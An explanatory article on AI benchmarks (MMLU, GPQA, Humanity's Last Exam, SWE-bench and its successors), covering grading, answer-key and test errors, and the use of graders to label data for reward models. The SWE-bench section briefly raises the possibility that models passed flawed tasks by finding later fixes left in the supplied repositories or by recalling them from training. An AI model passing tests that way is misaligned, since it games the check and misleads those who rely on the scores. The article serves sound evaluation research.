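# Multitask knowledge benchmarks and software-engineering benchmarks: what they measure and how they serve to train reward models

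## How the two kinds of benchmark work

Multitask knowledge benchmarks and software-engineering benchmarks are two kinds of standardised test for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them, so anyone can compare models on the same material. A knowledge benchmark is an exam in which a model answers hundreds or thousands of questions across many academic subjects, and a program marks the answers against a key. Most software-engineering benchmarks are repository benchmarks, in which a model has to change the code in a repository (a software project's files and their full history), usually to fix a bug. A program then runs tests on the changed code.

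Much of what people claim about how well AI systems reason or write code rests on scores from these two kinds of benchmark. OpenAI also uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about whether a new model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flaws in a test can distort such decisions. The same tasks are also used to train reward models, which score the answers of other models. Both evaluation and training depend on the grader, the rule or program that decides whether an answer counts as right.

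### Exams across many subjects

By 2020 the usual tests were becoming too easy for language models. Models had passed human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and had nearly matched people on its harder successor about a year after that came out. In response, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of what a model has learned during pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text and books. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and some subjects appear at more than one level, such as high-school and professional psychology. The test itself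 uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 in each subject. The rest serve as worked examples and for tuning.

Every question has four options. For example, one question in the high-school mathematics set is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends of the list count. Just subtracting 25 from 100 gives the wrong option, 75.

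In the original procedure, the prompt gives the subject, up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with the word "Answer". The grader then takes as the model's choice whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which that letter matches the key.

Blind guessing scores 25%, so the bottom quarter of the scale carries almost no information. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among n options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, which on this crude assumption means that it knew about a quarter of the answers. The three smaller versions scored close to 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about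 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam results where they had them and educated guesses otherwise.

Leading models have since passed that mark, scoring above 90% by the beginning of 2025 (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A test is of little use for ranking strong models when they all get nine questions in ten right. Scores had begun to cluster earlier. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later most of its rivals still scored between 86% and 87%.

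That plateau led Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) to rebuild the test as *MMLU-Pro*. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 broader domains. Then they ran eight small open models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added new problems from a website of worked science exercises and from two existing collections of university-level questions. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, wrote additional wrong options to bring each question up to ten, and human experts checked the result and deleted supposedly wrong options that were in fact correct. The finished set has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options each, and 83% of the questions have the full ten. Blind guessing now yields a score of roughly 11%.

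Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model that Wang and colleagues tried, fell from 87.4% to 72.6%, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo widened from one point to nine. Some of this drop follows from the method, because removing the questions that weak models can answer makes a test harder, whatever the remaining questions measure. Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, provides better evidence that MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning. It raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro, while most models did better on the original MMLU by answering directly. Knowledge still matters a good deal, though. Wang and colleagues traced 39% of 120 GPT-4o mistakes to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

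When a model writes out its reasoning, the grader has to find the chosen letter in the text, and conventions differ. Wang and colleagues' program searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then tries a second pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives no points for a question if the model does not put its answer in the required form. Under this rule, a model that often formats its answers badly can score below chance even if it chooses the right option more often than guessing would.

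GPQA adds questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a doctorate in the field get 65% right, while skilled people from outside it get 34%, even after half an hour or more with unrestricted web access. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

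Humanity's Last Exam adds research-level questions across a broad range of subjects. Phan and colleagues collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, offering $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. They first tested each question on several of the strongest models of the day, and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and two rounds of review cut these to the 2,500 now public. The organisers keep a further set private to detect models that have overfitted to the public one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. Since the same quantity can be written as a fraction or a decimal, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) judges whether an answer matches the key. The first scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only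 on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were low partly because questions the models could answer had been filtered out.

### A repository task, step by step

Most coding tests before 2023 set small, self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes tasks closer to a programmer's daily work from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. There, a user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A contributor responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Careful contributors include tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. A merged pull request with tests therefore provides a problem, a solution and a way to check other solutions.

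One of the simplest tasks comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the issue and the fix. Django's check on new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break, because the text pattern it used ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of a text or just before a final line break. The human-written change that resolved the issue, known as the gold patch, alters two lines to replace the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

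Jimenez and colleagues turn such a case into a task by first restoring the repository to its state just before the pull request. They keep the text of the issue but omit comments made after work on the fix began, since those might reveal the solution. They then separate the pull request's changes to test files from the rest of its changes, which they call the gold patch.

Next they run the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the gold patch. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second, called fail-to-pass tests, show that the issue is resolved. In the Django case, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that Django rejects it. Tests that pass both times, called pass-to-pass or regression tests, check that a fix doesn't break something else, for instance by making Django reject ordinary usernames. They drop candidates that have no fail-to-pass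 tests or whose code will not install. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped candidates whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue.

The model then receives the old code and the issue text, but not the tests or the gold patch. In 2023 no model could take in a whole repository, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files that looked relevant and pasted them into the prompt. Models now usually work inside a scaffold, a program that lets them open files, search directories, edit code and run commands. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one that shows the model a hundred lines of a file at a time. In both setups, the model then submits its own patch.

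The grader restores the old code, applies the model's patch and the hidden tests, and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A patch that passes eight of nine required tests scores the same as an empty one. The grader does not compare the patch with the gold patch, so a model that left Django's pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks would presumably pass too. The benchmark score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks that the model resolves.

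SWE-bench contains 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python repositories. Jimenez and colleagues filtered 93,139 pull requests down to 11,407 candidates, then eliminated four fifths of those by running the tests. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository holds 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The gold patch changes an average of 33 lines in one or two files. So most of the difficulty, at least for the models of 2023, was in finding the code to change. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when the search program chose its files and 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the gold patch edits.

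A median of 51 tests per task check that older functions still work, but only 40% of the tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the issue is resolved.

### From SWE-bench to Verified and Pro

Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible or nearly impossible because the tests required details that the issue didn't mention, or failed because of the environment they ran in. In 2024, OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers independently judging each one, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The task format and the grader stayed the same.

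The review made the set cleaner but also shifted it toward small issues, since issues clear enough to pass three reviewers tend to be small. The reviewers estimated how long an engineer who knew the code would need for each task. Brand and Denain report that the estimate was under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. A high score on Verified is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a software engineer's work.

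SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark built in the same way, with longer and more realistic tasks. The tasks come from the history of feature changes in public and private repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. The model must again make new tests pass without breaking existing behaviour. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation after an audit in which it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

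### The best scores so far

Laboratories choose which benchmarks to publish when they launch a model, and they tend to drop those on which it no longer scores well or stands out from other models. MMLU and MMLU-Pro have disappeared from the main tables. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, nor Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, has a row for them. Anthropic's page also omits SWE-bench and lists newer coding tests such as FrontierCode. The highest figures for the two main SWE-bench successors come from R&D World (2026), which compiled them in June from the laboratories' technical documents. The highest figure for GPQA Diamond comes from an October run by Epoch AI, which the aggregator site LLM Reference lists.

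| Benchmark | Task type | Size | Grader | Best score and date | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects | 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them in the test set | Answer key | Above 90%, January 2025 | Phan and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions with up to ten options in 14 domains | 12,032 questions | Answer key | 72.6%, GPT-4o, June 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
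| GPQA Diamond | Four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 198 questions, from 448 in GPQA | Answer key | 96.4%, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short-answer and multiple-choice questions in over 100 subjects | 2,500 public questions | Answer key, with a model as judge | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench | Issues in 12 Python repositories | 2,294 tasks | Software tests | 3.79%, Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Jimenez and colleagues |
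| SWE-bench Verified | Reviewed subset of SWE-bench | 500 tasks | Software tests | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer feature changes in public and private repositories | 731 public tasks | Software tests | 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | R&D World |

The figures for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the original SWE-bench date from when people still published them, and current models would do far better. On GPQA Diamond, for example, scores rose from 39% for GPT-4 when the test came out to 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scores 0.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but that is less than the value of one question in the 198-question set, so the gap is too small to rank the two models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic already considered the test saturated when one of its models reached 94%.

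Scores also depend on test conditions. Claude Mythos 5 gets 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them. Claude 2's 1.96% and the later 95.5% are not directly comparable, because the later figure comes from a cleaner set of tasks and from models that can explore the code themselves. Deliberate inflation seems to be a smaller concern, at least for multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely.

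### From grader to reward model

A reward model takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. It is usually a language model with further training for this task. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. A process reward model scores each step, so it can give a faulty step a low score even if the final answer is correct.

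The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 30% and N = 8, that is 94%. A perfect reward model would reach that rate, one that scored at random would stay at 30%, and one that gave high scores to confident wrong answers could do worse. Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, where the score on each answer guides changes to the answering model. Some uses require the reward model to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

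Training an outcome reward model requires many answers labelled right or wrong. Paying people to label them is slow and, for doctoral-level physics or a large code base, expensive. A benchmark avoids this because its grader works on any new answer. If a model answers the question about the list from 25 to 100 sixteen times, the key labels every solution that ends in 76 as right and all the others as wrong. Doing the same with all of MMLU-Pro produces 192,512 labelled solutions with no human marking. The Django task works the same way, with the hidden tests grading sixteen patches, although running software tests takes far more computing time than comparing letters.

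The tests make this possible, and tasks without them are less useful for it. Alongside SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training tasks whose pull requests did not have to include tests. They trained two models on these tasks to imitate the gold patches. But a task without tests provides no way to tell whether a new patch is good or bad.

The labels are only as accurate as the grader. On multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess earns the same label as a sound derivation. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets 70% right with four options, and one in seven of the solutions labelled "right" is a guess. With ten options, the proportion drops to one in sixteen. The larger number of options in MMLU-Pro is therefore a reason to prefer it to MMLU as training material, regardless of how hard the questions are. Process reward models also need labels for each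 step, which an answer key doesn't provide. Those labels have to come from human annotators, from a stronger model, or from restarting the solution many times at each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

Training a model on a benchmark's questions also makes them an invalid test of that model. Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by taking their training tasks from 37 repositories that are not among the 12 used in the test.

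## Inspecting the questions and answer keys of knowledge benchmarks

A wrong answer key penalises models that get the question right, and a reward model trained on that key learns the mistake. The most direct way to find such errors is to have subject experts re-mark the questions.

### Re-marking MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 5,700 questions, 100 picked at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts shared the work. They searched for each question's original source, often a practice exam or a textbook's online material, and compared its answer with MMLU's. They could overrule the source if they thought it was wrong. When they could not find the source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites.

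The experts then checked, in this order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were right, and whether the answer key was correct. They gave each faulty question one of five labels, and the labelled set is called MMLU-Redux.

| Fault | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include | 2.47% |
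| Unclear options | An astronomy question prints 10^16 as 1016 | 0.44% |
| No right option | A chemistry question had five options, and MMLU dropped the fifth, which was the answer | 0.62% |
| Several right options | A logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | A statistics answer differs from the one on the website it came from | 1.42% |

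Together these come to an estimated 6.49% of the whole benchmark. In the sample, 338 questions (5.9%) were faulty. The estimate is higher because it weights each subject by its size, and the largest subject, professional law, has a fault rate of 18%. Law accounts for about 30% of the faulty questions in the estimate. Each subject's rate comes from just 100 questions, so sampling error could move the total by about a percentage point either way.

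The number of faulty questions per 100 varies widely by subject, from 57 in virology, 26 in logical fallacies and 25 in college chemistry to none in nine subjects. Many of the faults look like copying errors. In virology, 33 keys were wrong, often on easy questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect an error in extracting the questions from a textbook's student material. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed option D out.

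One item in MMLU's logical fallacies set reads, in full, "All things that are spoiled are inedible. Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." The source told students to name the fallacy, but MMLU omits that instruction. A model that infers the task can probably still answer, because the argument plainly uses "spoiled" in two senses, but a strict marker would call the question faulty.

How far experts agree on such cases depends on the subject. Gema and colleagues had three annotators mark the same questions in five of the worst subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.64 in human sexuality. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) independently re-marked high-school mathematics and agreed with MMLU-Redux on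 99 of the 100 questions that both covered. They differed on the other question because an MMLU-Redux expert had mistakenly changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Removing the faulty questions greatly changes scores in the subjects with the most of them. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions in the sample.

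The effect on rankings is less clear than Gema and colleagues suggest. They note that one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 16th place in virology to first. But the old rank came from a longer list of models, and the new one from a list of ten. Llama also tied for first with three others, and only three questions separated the top of the ten from the bottom. Their other main example is GPT-4, which fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality. Faulty questions can't explain this drop. A model that gets 91% of the subject's 131 questions right misses about 12, so it must get at least 71 of the 83 sound questions right, or 86%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way the grader read the model's answers.

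### The highest score a truthful model could get

If a model always gave the correct answer and every faulty question had a wrong key, the model would be marked wrong on exactly the faulty questions and score 100% − 6.49%, or about 93.5%.

This is only a rough ceiling, because wrong keys make up less than a quarter of the faults. When no option is right, the model has to guess and matches the key a quarter of the time. When two options are right, it matches about half the time. Adding these losses to the wrong keys gives 1.42 + 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 1.54, or about 2.7 points. The unclear questions are harder to account for, because the model loses nothing more if it interprets them correctly, but another 2.2 points if it has to guess on all of them. On these assumptions, the ceiling is somewhere between 95% and 97%.

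The same calculation for virology gives a ceiling of 50% to 62%. The best models' score of 60% was therefore close to the most that a model with perfect knowledge would be expected to score, though it looks like a serious gap in their knowledge. A model that has memorised the key's wrong answers can score above the ceiling. Leading models passed 90% on MMLU by the beginning of 2025, so faults in the test probably accounted for a good part of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

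### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The answers to harder questions are more difficult to check. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used its agent Crow and outside experts to examine the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

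One question that FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. People have made only a few atoms of this element, and chemists predict that it would be a solid.

The organisers kept only questions that models got wrong, which helps explain the high rate, because a question with a wrong key almost always passes that filter. If just 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to human reviewers, or 16%. The organisers did not expect those reviewers to verify every solution in full.

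The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, responded in the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Before release, they had asked students from top US universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions. Auditors, organisers and the question's author discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems, repeated the audit on a new sample of 200, and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be five percentage points higher or lower.

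In response to FutureHouse's criticism, the organisers also commissioned a review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. The counting rule therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both are fair objections to checking answers against the literature. But an answer that outside experts can't confirm is a weak basis for marking a model wrong, even if the answer is true.

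The organisers paid people to report errors after the release and announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. If every disputed answer in the public set were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. The highest score so far is 74%, by a model using tools.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. These numbers don't give an error rate, because many of the revisions corrected only the written solution, which isn't used in grading.

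Their model scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the full set and 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%. Most of the other models' scores give almost the same share. Some changes only repaired notation, so 26% is better read as an upper limit on the serious errors they found and fixed. It excludes any errors among the uncertain questions.

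One of their corrections shows that it can be hard to tell a wrong key from a badly specified question. The question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes the next words and a slower target model accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The official answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. The chance of accepting a word is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, which is 1 when the models are identical. Their answer is correct for the algorithm, but rounding can make the old one correct on real hardware.

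Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. Some of that gain may come from the revision method, which used the models' own answers as part of the evidence for changing a key. The models also looked less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on these questions, so some of the confident answers originally marked wrong were probably correct. None of the seven models with published scores overtook another, though one tie broke. Errors in Humanity's Last Exam seem to distort the models' scores much more than their ranking.

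### MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Gema and colleagues report that MMLU-Pro still contains errors from the original MMLU despite expert checks, though they don't say how many. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) describes a way to search for leftover errors in MMLU-Pro's computer science questions. The method estimates how reliable each of a model's predictions is, then picks out the questions where a reliable prediction contradicts the answer key.

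Automatic searches like these would save experts a lot of time, but their results so far are mixed. Gema and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to find the faults in MMLU-Redux. Claude 3 Opus, when given relevant passages from the web, found 84% of them, but it also flagged so many sound questions that its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that were right, was only 28 out of 100. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tests warning signs based on the probabilities that models give to the options. These caught between two and four of the nine known faults in a sample of 373 MMLU questions. Nine faults are too few for a precise estimate, but the result supports using such signals to choose which questions a person should review, not to replace the reviewer.

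The best model's answers now differ from the key on only about seven of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Even if the key were wrong on all seven, its error rate would be under 4%, unless the model has also learned some of the key's wrong answers.

### What the questions cover

A benchmark whose answer key has no errors can still be a poor sample of what people want to know about a model. Professional law, moral scenarios and a miscellaneous set make up 23% of MMLU's test questions, while college chemistry makes up 0.7%. When every question counts equally, improving at US bar-exam questions raises a model's score far more than improving at chemistry. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are on mathematics and 9% are on the humanities and social sciences combined.

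MMLU also mixes recall questions with multi-step problems. The miscellaneous questions cover plain facts about films and celebrities, and many of the global facts questions come directly from the websites of Our World in Data and the Pew Research Center. But most of the college mathematics questions need expert knowledge and reasoning, as do about 30% of the machine learning questions. The overall score doesn't separate the two kinds, so a model that recalls more facts can score higher without reasoning any better.

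Many questions are based on a US setting. The law and accounting questions rely on US rules, usually without mentioning it, and the professional psychology questions follow a licensing exam used in most US states and Canadian provinces. One asks who is legally responsible for setting minimum standards of professional competence, and the answer depends on the country. Global MMLU (Singh and colleagues, 2024), a separate re-evaluation, examined which questions are culturally biased, and Gema and colleagues observed a similar Western bias in their sample. The questions are also in English, as are those of Humanity's Last Exam. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would advise a lawyer in Kenya or answer in Swahili.

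Knowledge benchmarks contain no questions that need a long or open-ended answer, because an answer key can't grade them. Humanity's Last Exam bans such questions for this reason, and states that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research autonomously.

### How a model reached its answer

Experts who recheck a benchmark's questions and answer key can't tell whether a model worked out its answer, remembered it or guessed, since all three can produce the same letter.

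Scores on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic don't show whether models have memorised the answers. Some models did at least as well on these questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that memorisation may be the reason. But 20 of the 31 faulty questions in the two subjects have several right options, and a model can match the key on one of these by picking a right option. A model that knows the truth should rarely match a wrong key, so questions with wrong keys would be a better test, but there are only three of them, which is too few.

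## Inspecting software tasks and the tests that grade them

Repository benchmarks grade patches with tests instead of an answer key. Developers wrote these tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, but SWE-bench uses them to judge every fix a model might write. A test can therefore reject a correct patch because it checks some detail of the original fix (a false negative), or accept a wrong patch because it never runs the faulty code (a false positive).

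### What SWE-bench Verified contains

Five of the twelve repositories supply more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Brand and Denain, and the five smallest supply about 8%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and reorganisation of existing code 4%. The fixes are short, changing an average of five lines for tasks that the reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, 14 for those of up to an hour, and 50 for those of one to four hours. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

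The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had engineers fix four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes each. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The developers judged, among other things, how clear each issue was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions.

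Brand and Denain estimate that between 5% and 10% of the remaining tasks are still faulty. They took five of the best leaderboard entries of mid-2025 and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the rate also to tasks that only one or two entries solved raises the figure to 10%. They were deliberately strict, and rejected one task because the issue mentions only negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes, which a careful programmer might well have handled anyway. But the estimate also assumes that the tasks most entries solve are sound.

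### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI re-examined its own benchmark in February 2026 and found more faults. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of the 82 (35.5% of the 138), the tests enforce details of how the original developer wrote the fix. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests check features not mentioned in the issue. The other seven have assorted problems.

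One task with an over-strict test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a part of pylint that draws class diagrams, to show the types that programmers have written into their code. The original developer put some of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file imports this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function of another name, Python can't load the test file, and the patch fails before any diagrams are checked.

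A task from sympy, a Python library for algebra, illustrates the second fault. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which x^n and a leave the same remainder on division by p. When p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, but the issue reports that the function omits it. For example, when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 should be among the solutions. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The model is given only the issue about zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given but failed on the others.

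The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, but scores have since risen far above 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026), which runs all models in the same simple scaffold, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Opus 5 therefore failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82, it would still have passed 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly or completely impossible.

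This could happen in several ways. OpenAI says its own models had seen some of the fixes in training. Models could also have found the fix during the test, since the copies of the repositories supplied with SWE-bench at one time included later changes. Or they may have legitimately inferred the missing detail from the surrounding code, as OpenAI concedes a model might do with `get_annotation`. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks, since o3 only had to fail some of its 64 runs for a task to enter the audit. Differences in which tasks an evaluator runs can't explain most of the 13-point gap. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

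In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for over-strict tests across the whole benchmark, including the tasks that models usually solve. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. A task counts as over-strict only if both models answer no. On held-out tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

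They flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. One of these is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone submits an extremely large year. The test passes only if the code returns the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values would also stop the crash, and would match how the field already treats other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

The 30 best public submissions to the leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the others. By the same arithmetic as before, Opus 5 must have solved at least 102 of the 117, or 87%. Newer models evidently produce many of the details that the issues leave open. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent can do this by guessing, by inferring the detail from the repository or by recalling it from training, and their results don't distinguish between these. But they report four tasks where the test requires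 an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list, and nearly all of the top submissions make that choice, so a test that is unfair in principle can still reject very few patches.

To find out how many good patches the tests had rejected, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Some would have passed any weaker test. When they made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound.

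The estimates of 5–10%, 16% and 23% differ partly because they count different things. Brand and Denain started from tasks that nearly every entry failed, and OpenAI from tasks that one model often failed. Aggarwal and Hu count any task whose tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most fixes pass. Their figure is the most relevant to anyone using the tests to label new patches, because a model sampled many times will eventually write an unusual but correct fix that the tests reject.

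### Wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's audit of Verified examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it could reveal little about lax tests. Researchers have to start from patches that passed to find false positives.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches written by SWE-agent, a scaffold running GPT-4. Each patch had passed all the tests for its task in the full SWE-bench. Three of the researchers compared each one by hand with the gold patch. They judged 78 (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and attributed these passes to weak tests. For another 82 (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Discarding both groups left 91 sound fixes and cut SWE-agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

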